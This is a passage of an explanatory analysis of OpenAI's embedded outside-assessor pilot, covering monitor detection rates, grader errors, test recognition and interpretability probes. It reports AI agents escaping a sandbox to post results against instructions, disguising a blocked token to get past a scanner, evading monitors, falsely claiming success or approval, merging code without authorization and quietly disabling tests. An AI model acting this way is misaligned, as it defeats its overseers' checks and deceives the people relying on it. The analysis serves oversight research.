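Finding no failures in this run would be much weaker evidence about other runs than finding some. METR can't estimate from a single run how much runs differ, and OpenAI didn't pick this one at random. The largest run may be worse than a typical one because it gives the model the most practice at exploiting flaws, or better because OpenAI's staff watched it most carefully. It is also only the largest "to date". By the time METR finishes, OpenAI may be training a more capable model in a larger run, and a clean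 result from the old run would be weak reassurance about the new one.

### Would the monitors notice?

OpenAI describes its own monitoring in *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026. It uses three approaches. Static evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests, measure risks OpenAI already knows about. Monitoring covers what models do during training and internal deployment, and OpenAI supplements it with simulations of deployment. Adversarial auditing is a deliberate search for cases where a model's alignment fails. OpenAI acknowledges that each approach has shortcomings.

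As with Apollo's claim about reasoning, a monitor can fail because the chain of thought contains no evidence of misbehavior or because the monitor doesn't understand the evidence. Monitorability, as OpenAI uses the term, requires both evidence and understanding, and the remedy depends on which is missing. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehavior. If all of the chains of thought contained evidence and the monitor understood only 80% of them, OpenAI needs a better monitor. If only 80% contained evidence and the monitor understood all of those, a better monitor reading the same text wouldn't help.

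In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal misalignment monitoring and found several novel vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. Because the testers in both exercises were deliberately looking for weak points, their results can't establish what share of misbehavior the monitors miss.

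It might seem that OpenAI could work out that share from the monitors' own records. It can't. Imagine that OpenAI's agents complete a million runs, of which 100 contain misbehavior, and that a monitor flags 80% of those 100 along with 1% of the innocent runs:

| | Misbehavior | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

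Staff who read every flagged run will find 80 real cases, even if 1,000 runs contained misbehavior and the monitor missed the other 920. The flagged records would look practically the same, because the misses are all among the runs nobody read. METR could read a sample of the unflagged runs, but in this example only about one in 50,000 contains anything wrong.

More than 99% of the flags in the table are also false alarms. A monitor can catch more misbehavior by flagging more runs, but it is useless if it flags everything. So METR would need to report the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

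The practical alternative is to give the monitor cases that METR already knows to be bad. If it flags 80 out of 100, the estimated detection rate is 80%. The simplest formula for the 95% interval around that estimate is

0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), which gives about 72% to 88%.

The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, runs from roughly 71% to 87%. With 1,000 cases and the same detection rate, it would narrow to 77–82%.

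Adding cases in this way reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. The estimate still applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose 60 of the 100 cases involve ordinary cheating on programming tasks, and the monitor flags all 60. The other 40 involve agents interfering with each other's work, and it flags 20. The overall rate is 80%, but if most of the misbehavior inside OpenAI is interference, the monitor will catch only about half of it, which is well outside the interval. Testing more cases in the same proportions would make the misleading figure look more precise. METR would do better to report a separate rate for each kind of behavior, even though each would have a wider interval.

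The alignment assessment could help here by supplying real cases, which are better than staged ones. Suppose METR searches a set of rollouts without looking at the monitor's flags and finds 40 failures, 30 of which the monitor had also flagged. This suggests that the monitor detects 75% of failures. If it correctly flagged 60 failures in all in the same rollouts, the total would be about 80. METR and the monitor found 70 between them (60 + 40 − 30), so about ten remain that neither has seen.

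Ecologists count fish in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch are marked. The method assumes that being caught once doesn't make a fish easier to catch again. That assumption is doubtful for monitors. If METR and the monitor both tend to find the failures that a model describes openly in its chain of thought, their findings will overlap too much, and the true number of unseen failures will be higher than ten.

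Even an accurate detection rate doesn't measure what happens after a monitor flags an agent. METR's control question is whether agents could get away with serious harm, which depends on how quickly someone reads the flag and whether they can stop the agent. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the unapproved message board, but this didn't stop the agents. If a monitor had flagged the same agent, the flag would have counted as a successful detection.

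## What is Transluce asked to find out?

Transluce will judge the scope and quality of the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs as part of post-training, whereas Apollo and METR will mostly look at OpenAI's models and monitors. Transluce won't certify any model. A badly behaved model can pass a poor test. Transluce could also think well of the evaluations and still leave readers more worried about the models, because a good test may find a lot of bad behavior.

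In the letter introducing the lab, Transluce's founders said they wanted to build tools for understanding AI systems and use them to drive an industry standard. They wanted the tools to be scalable, because existing methods took a lot of manual work, and open, because they thought decisions about whether a model is safe to release should be discussed publicly. One of the lab's products, Docent, helps people analyze what AI agents have done. According to Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, the lab's systems have helped to build and improve HAL and SWE-bench, two popular evaluations of agents, and developers have used them to align models such as Claude 4. Anyone can inspect HAL and SWE-bench, but OpenAI's internal evaluations aren't public, so outsiders will find it harder to check Transluce's judgment of them.

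The pilot lasts six weeks from early December 2026, and Transluce is doing it without pay. Its staff will work on site, where Transluce expects to have:

- a handful of OpenAI models with their raw chains of thought, including at least one internal-only model, about which it may not publish results;
- selected alignment evaluations that OpenAI has not made public;
- a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs;
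- safety case documentation.

It can also run some of its own tools and evaluations on the available models.

Transluce wrote in a post dated 13 November that the pilot would start in early December. Six weeks from then is about mid-January. Some reports give 2027 as Transluce's start date, but that is when OpenAI and Transluce intend to conduct the follow-up.

The safety case documents may be the most useful item on the list, because they should show what OpenAI thinks each test proves. For example, if a model almost never lies when a test asks it short questions about a product, that is decent evidence about how it would behave as a customer service chatbot. But a safety case might cite the same result to argue that the model won't deceive OpenAI's engineers during a week of unsupervised programming, and that argument could be bad even if the test is sound.

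### Coverage

Transluce's post mentions deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which are broad categories. Deception includes telling a user that a program works when it doesn't, and hiding a side effect from the developer. Manipulation might mean flattering someone into a decision or frightening them into it. An evaluation labelled "deception" may test only one kind, so Transluce can't judge coverage from the labels. It would have to list the known ways that models misbehave and look for a test that would catch each one.

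OpenAI has already found gaps of this sort. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's chat tool. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so a test with a ten-minute limit would probably have made the new model look as well behaved as the earlier ones.

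In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable on its own. A test whose grader scores one action at a time can therefore miss the failure even if it includes the right situation.

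OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations, and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. But evaluations built this way cover only the failures that someone noticed.

Transluce can also use incidents from its own research. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about as many. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Transluce could check which of OpenAI's evaluations, if any, would have caught each of these incidents.

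The materials may not be enough for a firm answer, because the transcripts on Transluce's list come from training and evaluation runs, while the problems with OpenAI's long-running model arose during internal use. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

Another problem is that Transluce sees only selected evaluations. If none of them tests whether a model manipulates people over a long conversation, Transluce can't tell from them whether OpenAI has no such test or just didn't share it. A complete list of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with a line on what each one measures, would resolve most of this uncertainty without OpenAI having to share more of the tests themselves.

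The choice of tests can decide what a developer concludes about its own methods. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AI systems before the main reinforcement learning. Documents about misaligned AI made the model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, although the effect tended to disappear after later training. The effect did not carry over to different, more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior.

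### Scoring

Testers also have to decide whether the model behaved badly in each attempt. With thousands of attempts, they usually rely on an automated grader, often another AI model, and these graders make mistakes.

An evaluation might report deception in 100 of 5,000 attempts, or 2%. If the grader catches only half of all deception and raises no false alarms, about 200 attempts were deceptive, and the true rate is about 4%.

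False alarms push the other way. Let p be the true share of attempts that are deceptive, s the share of deceptive attempts that the grader catches, and f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r is then

r = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (r − f) / (s − f).

With r = 2%, s = 50% and f = 0, the formula gives the 4% above. If the grader also flags 1% of honest attempts, the true rate falls to about 2%. The reported figure is then right only because two errors happen to cancel out. About half of the flagged attempts are honest, and the grader misses an equal number of dishonest ones. If the grader flags 2% of honest attempts, the formula gives a true rate of zero, so when the behavior is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can account for the whole result.

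To estimate s and f, Transluce could read a sample of transcripts itself, both flagged and unflagged. In the version without false alarms, 4,900 attempts are unflagged and 100 of them are deceptive, or one in 49, so a random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts should contain about ten deceptive ones. Because a test is meant to tempt the model, this is much more practical than looking for what a monitor misses during ordinary work, where there may be one bad run in tens of thousands. Ten is still few enough that, allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 5.6%.

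Raw chains of thought should make the reading more accurate. A model that tells a user "all the tests passed" when two of them failed may be lying, or it may have misread the output. The answer looks the same either way, but the reasoning before it may show whether the model knew about the failures.

The grader's accuracy can also differ between models, which is more dangerous than a constant error because it can hide an increase in deception. Suppose the grader catches half of the current model's deception but only a quarter of the next model's, because the next model deceives more subtly. If the measured rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the true rate has risen from 4% to 6%. Transluce should therefore check the grader separately on each model it has, rather than measure the error once on an old model and apply the same correction to every later score.

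*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, raises a similar doubt about a real comparison. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on an alignment measure, but the commentary describes Astra as highly aware of evaluations and very good at evading monitors, and argues that this makes it hard to be confident that the model is relatively aligned. The higher score is consistent with Astra being better aligned, but also with it having become harder to catch.

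Sometimes the standard changes rather than the grader. OpenAI has published a set of tests for compliance with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and newer models score higher on them. OpenAI expected some of that increase because the Model Spec has changed since it trained the older models, so the tests grade those models against rules they weren't trained on. It says the results also reflect real improvement. To see how much, an assessor could also grade the old and new models against the older rules.

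Some behavior is so rare that it may not appear even once in 5,000 attempts. Transluce has worked on this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab proposed a way to put a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language.

A lower bound can show that an evaluation's estimate is too low. As a simplified example, suppose a search finds a type of request that makes up one in 500 of all user requests, and the model deceives in 60% of its answers to it. The model's overall rate of deception is then at least 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, even if it is honest everywhere else. If OpenAI's evaluation had put the rate for the same mix of requests at 0.01%, that figure must be too low. A lower bound can't confirm a low estimate, because a search that finds no deception may have covered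 the wrong requests.

### Recognizing the test

Even an evaluation with good coverage and an accurate grader can mislead if the model recognizes the test. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that such recognition has already influenced some results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats this problem together with external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test.

The easiest check is to search the chains of thought for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". That finds some cases, but a model may recognize an evaluation without saying so. When Anthropic chose case studies from its own audits, it picked transcripts in which the model never said it was in an evaluation, and warned that this was far from enough.

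Another approach is to measure how realistic the test is. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) does this for Petri, an automated auditor that stages situations for a model. Its "realism win rate" measures how hard it is to distinguish the staged transcripts from real ones. In audits for reward hacking, the rate averaged only 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use.

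The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps the models would have behaved the same way however realistic the audit was, so the cruder audits were already roughly right. Or perhaps the improved audits were still too easy to recognize, which remains a real possibility at 32.8%.

Transluce could try something similar on OpenAI's evaluations. It could take a test, replace the details that reveal it as a test (such as a company with an obviously invented name, or a password left in a file called "secrets"), and run it again on the same model. If deception rises from 2% to 5%, the original figure depended partly on those details. If the rate doesn't change, Transluce would still have to show that the new version was harder to recognize as a test. Transluce would want examples of real work inside OpenAI to make the new version convincing, but these are not on its list of materials.

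Changing a test can also make it worse. Anthropic notes that failure rates may differ across models partly because it did not find the version of a setup most likely to bring out the failure in each one. A rewritten test might reduce deception only because the new wording removes the incentive to deceive. It would help to try several rewrites and report them all, including those that made no difference.

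### The follow-up in early 2027

Transluce has only six weeks, including the year-end holidays, so it will probably have to examine either a few evaluations closely or many superficially. It would learn more about scoring and realism by examining a few closely, and more about coverage by surveying many.

Transluce describes the follow-up as a more complete assessment of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with "broader and deeper embedded access", but the two organizations have not finalized the details. Transluce has not said which models it would see, whether it could examine the whole set of evaluations, or whether it would get transcripts from internal use.

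The pilot should help settle these questions. Transluce will report publicly what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If it asks for the full list of evaluations in December and OpenAI refuses, the follow-up will need to include that list to count as "complete". The timing is a little awkward because the pilot ends around mid-January and the follow-up is due early in the year, so Transluce may still be writing its first report on OpenAI while it negotiates with the company over access for the second.

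## What is Goodfire asked to do, and how does its role differ?

Goodfire is a startup that builds tools for looking inside AI models. It describes its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software. Its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

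Under the agreement, Goodfire will send interpretability researchers into OpenAI and use its own platform to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz. Monitoring here means watching how the model itself changes during training, which is different from the monitors that METR may test.

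The assignment probably grew out of OpenAI's need to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were investigating the breaches, and that OpenAI considered buying the company.

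### How interpretability works

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. A customer sees only the model's text output, but anyone who can run the model on their own equipment can also record the activations. The activations are unlabeled, so researchers have to find out which patterns correspond to a concept or a behavior.

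Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traces a real fault in the model OLMo 2 7B from its activations back to its training data. The model's developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes checkpoints from different points in training. One training stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches the model to favor the accepted response over the rejected one in pairs of responses to the same prompt.

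After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request came with an instruction about format. For example, the checkpoints before and after DPO would both refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but the later one would write it if the request also said "no more than 50 words".

The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one complied. They ran both responses through the earlier checkpoint, recorded the activations and averaged them over each response to get a single vector (a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction). Then, for each prompt, they subtracted the refusal's vector from the compliant response's vector, and they averaged the 150 differences. Averaging should mostly cancel out whatever was peculiar to one prompt and leave what the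 compliant responses had in common. Researchers call a vector used this way a probe.

So far the probe had shown only a correlation. It might have represented long answers, for example, since refusals are usually short. To check, the researchers steered the earlier checkpoint by adding the vector to its activations as it answered. The checkpoint began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction. There is no reason to expect a vector for long answers to reproduce that dependence on formatting.

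They then looked for the cause among the 378,000 pairs in the DPO data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's vector from the accepted one's and measured how closely the result, d, pointed in the same direction as the probe, b. The measure was cosine similarity:

cos(b, d) = (b · d) / (|b| × |d|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, b = (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with d = (4, 3) and 0 with d = (4, −3). Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers. The scores in the study ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The reverse was true in the lowest-scoring pairs.

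In the last check, the researchers changed the data, repeated the DPO training and counted harmful responses to 120 prompts they had not used to build the probe.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | None on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on the highest-scoring pairs | 78% | Small drop in mathematics |
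| Remove all data written by the four worst of the 20 AI models that generated it | 84% | No drop in mathematics |

The second row suggests that many of the pairs had reversed labels. Once the probe existed, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for having another AI model judge every pair. But the AI judge did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

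This study compared two checkpoints, but Goodfire could monitor a run by applying the same probe to every checkpoint OpenAI saves. If the average reading stayed flat for 25 checkpoints and then started to climb, OpenAI's researchers would know which stretch of training to examine, perhaps before the behavior was common enough for an ordinary test to detect.

### What outputs and reasoning text can miss

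Testing a model's outputs reveals only the behaviors that the testers thought to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a method that avoids this limit, tried mostly on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. The researchers ran the data through a model before training and used the model's activations to predict which behaviors DPO would strengthen or weaken. The predictions had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned.

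The method found that after training, the model had begun to praise users who sent it nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics. Goodfire's ordinary evaluations showed roughly no change in sycophancy because this change was too narrow to show up in the overall score. The method also found a change that nobody would have written an evaluation for. Training had made the model prone to writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

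The pilot gives Goodfire a more serious use for the same tools. Apollo will find it hard to prove intent from text alone when the chain of thought contains no sign of it. Suppose a model submits a subtly flawed experiment and never mentions the flaw in its chain of thought. Goodfire could build a probe from cases where a model is known to have recognized an error, check the probe by steering, and apply it to the suspicious run. A high reading at the flawed line would suggest that the model had noticed the flaw and left it there. Anthropic has already used interpretability in a similar way, to detect signs that a model thought it was being tested but didn't say so.

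### Where the method is still unreliable

Both Goodfire studies used DPO, in which the data exist before training starts. In an RL run, the model generates its own rollouts, so there is no finished dataset to inspect before training. When Goodfire published its method for predicting the effects of data, it was still planning to build live views of what a run was strengthening or suppressing. OpenAI now wants something very close to those live views, so some of the assignment is probably research into whether the method works on frontier RL.

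The most convincing check, retraining the model, will also be harder to repeat. It is affordable for a model the size of OLMo 2 7B, but OpenAI is unlikely to repeat its largest RL run to confirm a hunch about some of the data. It could instead steer the model or rerun a short stretch from a saved checkpoint, though a short rerun may miss an effect that takes weeks of training to build up.

A probe can also go out of date. If further training changes how the model represents a behavior, a probe from an early checkpoint may give a low reading on a later one even though the behavior is just as common. Goodfire would need to keep testing its probes on rollouts known to contain the behavior. Such rollouts are easy to get for ordinary cheating, but much harder to get for a kind of subversion that nobody has seen yet.

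Researchers often validate these tools by planting a fault and trying to find it. Goodfire altered training data so that a model brought up goblins in about half of its responses, in unrelated contexts, then used its method to find the cause and remove the effect. But a fault that appears this often is an easy test. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers planted quirks in a small version of OLMo 2, such as a habit of mentioning Italian food, either during the normal preference training or afterwards. The training method strongly affected how interpretable the resulting models were. A tool that finds planted faults may therefore do worse on faults that arise on their own.

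Finding a fault doesn't always lead to a fix, either. Goodfire could only partly remove the physics sycophancy and another fault, a tendency to give users invented web links on sensitive topics.

Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about how much of a model anyone can hope to understand. For years, the leading explanation for why individual neurons look unintelligible was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to train a second model to untangle the first, and then study the second model. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata revisited an early image model with a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars, and concluded that the neuron was detecting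 a V shape common to both.

Other researchers are doubtful. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at below 0.01%, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. The dispute matters much more for any claim to have searched a model thoroughly than it does for probes, because a probe needs only one useful direction, not an account of every neuron. If Hilton is even roughly right, Goodfire can report a worrying feature it finds in a model, but it can't rule out that there are others.

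### Contract research or assessment?

Apollo and Transluce will each report to the public on a question set in advance. By contrast, OpenAI wrote that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use Goodfire's findings to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns along the way, but OpenAI's description includes no claim for it to confirm or refute and no final report.

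Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and the description is fair whether or not OpenAI is paying. Suppose Goodfire finds ten faults in a run, OpenAI fixes eight, and Goodfire publishes a post about the three most interesting fixes. The post could be accurate and useful to other labs without telling readers that two faults remained. A report on the safety of the run would have to mention them.

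Helping to fix a model makes it harder to judge the model afterwards. Part of the problem is the same as in accounting, where auditors are not supposed to audit books they helped to keep. Interpretability adds a technical problem, similar to the one with penalizing bad-looking chains of thought. If OpenAI trains a model to lower a deception probe's reading, the probe may be useful for training, but it is no longer good evidence because the model may only have learned to represent deception differently. Goodfire could partly avoid this by keeping some probes out of training and using them only to check the results, although a model that learns to evade one probe may also evade similar ones.

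There is still a good case for having Goodfire in the pilot. Its methods need far more than a finished model. According to a September 2026 post by Ai2, Goodfire's work on Dolci required the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. Ai2 publishes all of these and OpenAI doesn't, so outsiders can do this kind of work on OpenAI's models only with the company's cooperation. The work may also do more direct good than an audit, because a researcher working alongside the training team can get a faulty reward fixed within a week of finding it, rather than describing it in a report months later. Mowshowitz, too, is glad that OpenAI is getting extra help with interpretability.

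Goodfire belongs in the pilot, but calling it a fourth independent assessor is misleading. Its work could become part of an independent assessment if OpenAI let the other assessors use it. For example, a validated probe for concealed errors would help Apollo test whether subversive reasoning is detectable, and Apollo could then publish its findings.

Goodfire announced the collaboration in a post on X. OpenAI has published much less about this agreement than about those with Apollo and Transluce. Its description omits the dates, the number of researchers Goodfire will send, and the models and training runs they will study. It also leaves unclear whether they will watch a run live or analyze saved checkpoints after it has finished. If they only see a run afterwards, they can still debug it, but any warning will come too late to change that run.

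## What may the assessors see, and who decides?

OpenAI decides most of what the assessors may see. Under the published terms, none of the four has a general right to inspect the company. Each agrees on a subject with OpenAI and then receives material relevant to it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's rule that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

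OpenAI already based outside testers' access on need under the old arrangement. It explained in 2025 that it gave them models intended for the public by default, and gave them more access when an evaluation required it. The list of things an assessor might need has since become much longer, and now includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

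People can disagree about what an evaluation needs, so it matters who decides. When OpenAI first announced in September that outside groups would assess models during training, it set no terms of access, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). The November agreements set those terms separately for each assessor.

### Agreeing on the scope

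The scope matters more than any later decision, because an assessor will find it hard to argue that it needs something outside its subject. In September 2026, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. The paper recommended covering at least three areas: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment. The pilot covers alignment well and monitoring in part. No assessor has agents' permissions as its main subject, even though permissions determine how much damage an agent can do before anyone reads a monitor's flag.

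OpenAI and Apollo seem to have agreed on a scope and then understood it differently. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the "full scope" of the assessment as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to Faisal.

These statements don't quite contradict each other, because Meinke was talking about the full scope and Chen about initial access. OpenAI may have planned to start with a small part of one training run and add more later. But even as a start, that would be narrow compared with the list OpenAI published for Apollo's first stage, which included more than one model and checkpoint, along with monitoring systems and the behaviors they flagged.

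OpenAI could reply that the list promised only "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" data, which could allow very limited access. Suppose a run trains a model on programming, web browsing and long conversations, and Apollo sees only the programming. It could check whether the programming tasks rewarded tampering, but it would learn nothing about the rewards for browsing and very little about what the model did later in OpenAI's offices. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI and Apollo were still talking in early December.

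METR's scope, a single training run, leaves less to argue about than Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models in general.

### Working on site

OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure, on-site environment. Transluce says its staff will work in a temporary workspace at OpenAI, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve the staff beforehand, and it also pays for the computing power.

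There is a good security argument for having the assessors work on site. A checkpoint that never leaves OpenAI's servers can't leak from an assessor's laptop, so OpenAI can show them more of its work there than it would send out. GovAI makes the same argument for embedded assessments in general.

The drawback is that whoever runs a computer system can usually record what people do on it. If OpenAI keeps such records, it could learn which transcripts an assessor keeps returning to, or what test the assessor is preparing, well before it sees a draft report. Under the old arrangement, OpenAI offered some testers zero data retention, which generally means that a company doesn't store testers' prompts or the model's responses. Transluce mentions no equivalent for the pilot.

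OpenAI might need such logs for security and might never use them for anything else. A simple rule that gave security staff access to the logs but denied it to the teams under assessment would help.

### What each assessor gets

The table compares what OpenAI or the assessor has said about each assignment. Apollo's column covers only the first stage of its assessment. METR's covers the search through one training run and leaves out the possible assessment of monitors. The last row relies on Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, who told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

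| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Selected ones | Not stated | Not stated | At least one |
| Checkpoints | Selected ones | Not stated | Relevant ones from one run | Not stated |
| Training data and records | Relevant data; records of interventions | Not stated | Rollouts from training and evaluations | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
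| Training code | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Raw chains of thought | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Monitoring records | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviors | Not stated | Misalignment monitoring records for the run | Not stated |
| Staff | Researchers OpenAI has approved; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
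| Internal messaging | No, according to Von Arx | No, according to Von Arx | No, according to Von Arx | No, according to Von Arx |

"Not stated" in the table doesn't mean "no". Goodfire's column is almost empty, but Goodfire may well have the deepest access to the models themselves, because analyzing their internals requires recording activations as they run. Neither Goodfire nor OpenAI has said which models it can access.

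Oddly, OpenAI includes source code in its general list of what assessors may receive, but not in the terms for any particular assessor. Training code could matter a great deal to Apollo and METR. Suppose an automatic check gives full marks whenever the word "passed" appears in an output file. An assessor with only the rollouts might notice that some strange attempts scored well, but would have to work out why. With the code, the assessor could quickly see the flaw and search for other checks written the same way, including those that no model has exploited yet.

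Only Transluce's terms explicitly include raw chains of thought, but Apollo and METR probably get them too. OpenAI had already let several outside organizations read its models' reasoning directly before the pilot. Apollo also could hardly judge whether subversive reasoning is detectable if it saw only summaries, because it would be testing the summarizer as much as the model.

Transluce's terms don't mention monitoring records. This is less of a problem because Transluce is assessing OpenAI's evaluations, and it can judge a good part of their quality from the tests and transcripts. Monitoring records would mainly help it check coverage, by showing misbehavior in real use that the tests didn't anticipate.

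### Asking for more

When Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides, and Transluce's announcement gives no criteria for the decision and no deadline.

Without a deadline for replies, a delay could hurt an assessment as much as a refusal. Suppose that in the second week, Transluce reads a safety case that relies on a test outside the selection it was given. It asks for the test, is refused after three working days, and appeals twice, waiting three more days each time. That takes nine of the 30 working days in a six-week pilot, before subtracting the holidays. If the second appeal succeeds, Transluce has to examine the test in the time left. Apollo has four months, so a few slow replies would matter less.

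OpenAI has an incentive to grant reasonable requests, because Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. But the incentive applies only to information that Transluce knows to ask for. An assessor that has never heard of an incident won't request its records, so there will be no refusal to publish.

Apollo has described its access as "scoped", and OpenAI can reportedly withhold material even within that scope because sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. Each of these grounds can be narrow or very broad, depending on how OpenAI applies it.

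Giving assessors the material they request is sometimes technically infeasible. OpenAI may not have kept every rollout from a run, or an engineer might need weeks to extract them in a usable form. An outsider will struggle to check this without knowing the systems. A decent test is whether OpenAI's own researchers can get the same material. If they query it every week, giving it to six more people in the same building is feasible.

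Security risk justifies withholding some material more than other material. A list of ways to get past OpenAI's monitors would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and possibly also in a later model's training data. But the on-site environment exists to deal with this kind of risk. If OpenAI requires assessors to work on its own machines for security, it would be strange to cite security as a reason not to let them read the relevant files there.

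Intellectual property is potentially the broadest ground for withholding information. Nearly everything about how a leading lab trains a model is a trade secret, including the mix of tasks, the design of the rewards and the changes staff made during the run. Apollo needs to see all three to judge whether training rewarded subversion. If OpenAI could withhold anything commercially valuable, it could prevent Apollo from testing most of the first claim in its assignment.

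Confidentiality is usually a better reason to restrict what an assessor publishes than to restrict what it reads. OpenAI's earlier contracts roughly followed this approach, requiring testers to keep secret almost anything about the company's technology and research. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, so withholding it from Apollo adds protection only against Apollo itself.

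It's understandable to want protection against that. Apollo has tested models for Anthropic and Meta, and a researcher who has seen how OpenAI designs its rewards would still know it when visiting a competitor. Barring assessors from moving between rival labs for some months would remove much of this risk, as would showing the most valuable details to only one or two members of the team. Either would weaken the assessment less than withholding the details from everyone.

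### Talking to employees

Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees on OpenAI's approved list, and have to involve OpenAI when anyone else approaches them with something substantive. When NPR asked about criticism of these restrictions, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. It also pointed to attestation, its process for confirming things that assessors learn informally.

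The reply works when Apollo reads about a change to a reward and wants to meet the engineer who made it, because Apollo can ask and OpenAI will probably agree. But an employee may want to tell Apollo something that the employee's managers would rather it didn't hear. Asking for permission doesn't help then, because OpenAI could infer from the request that someone has come forward. It isn't clear whether Apollo would have to name the person, or how much an employee could say before the conversation counted as substantive. Even a tip as short as "Look at the logs from late May" could be the most useful thing an assessor hears in four months.

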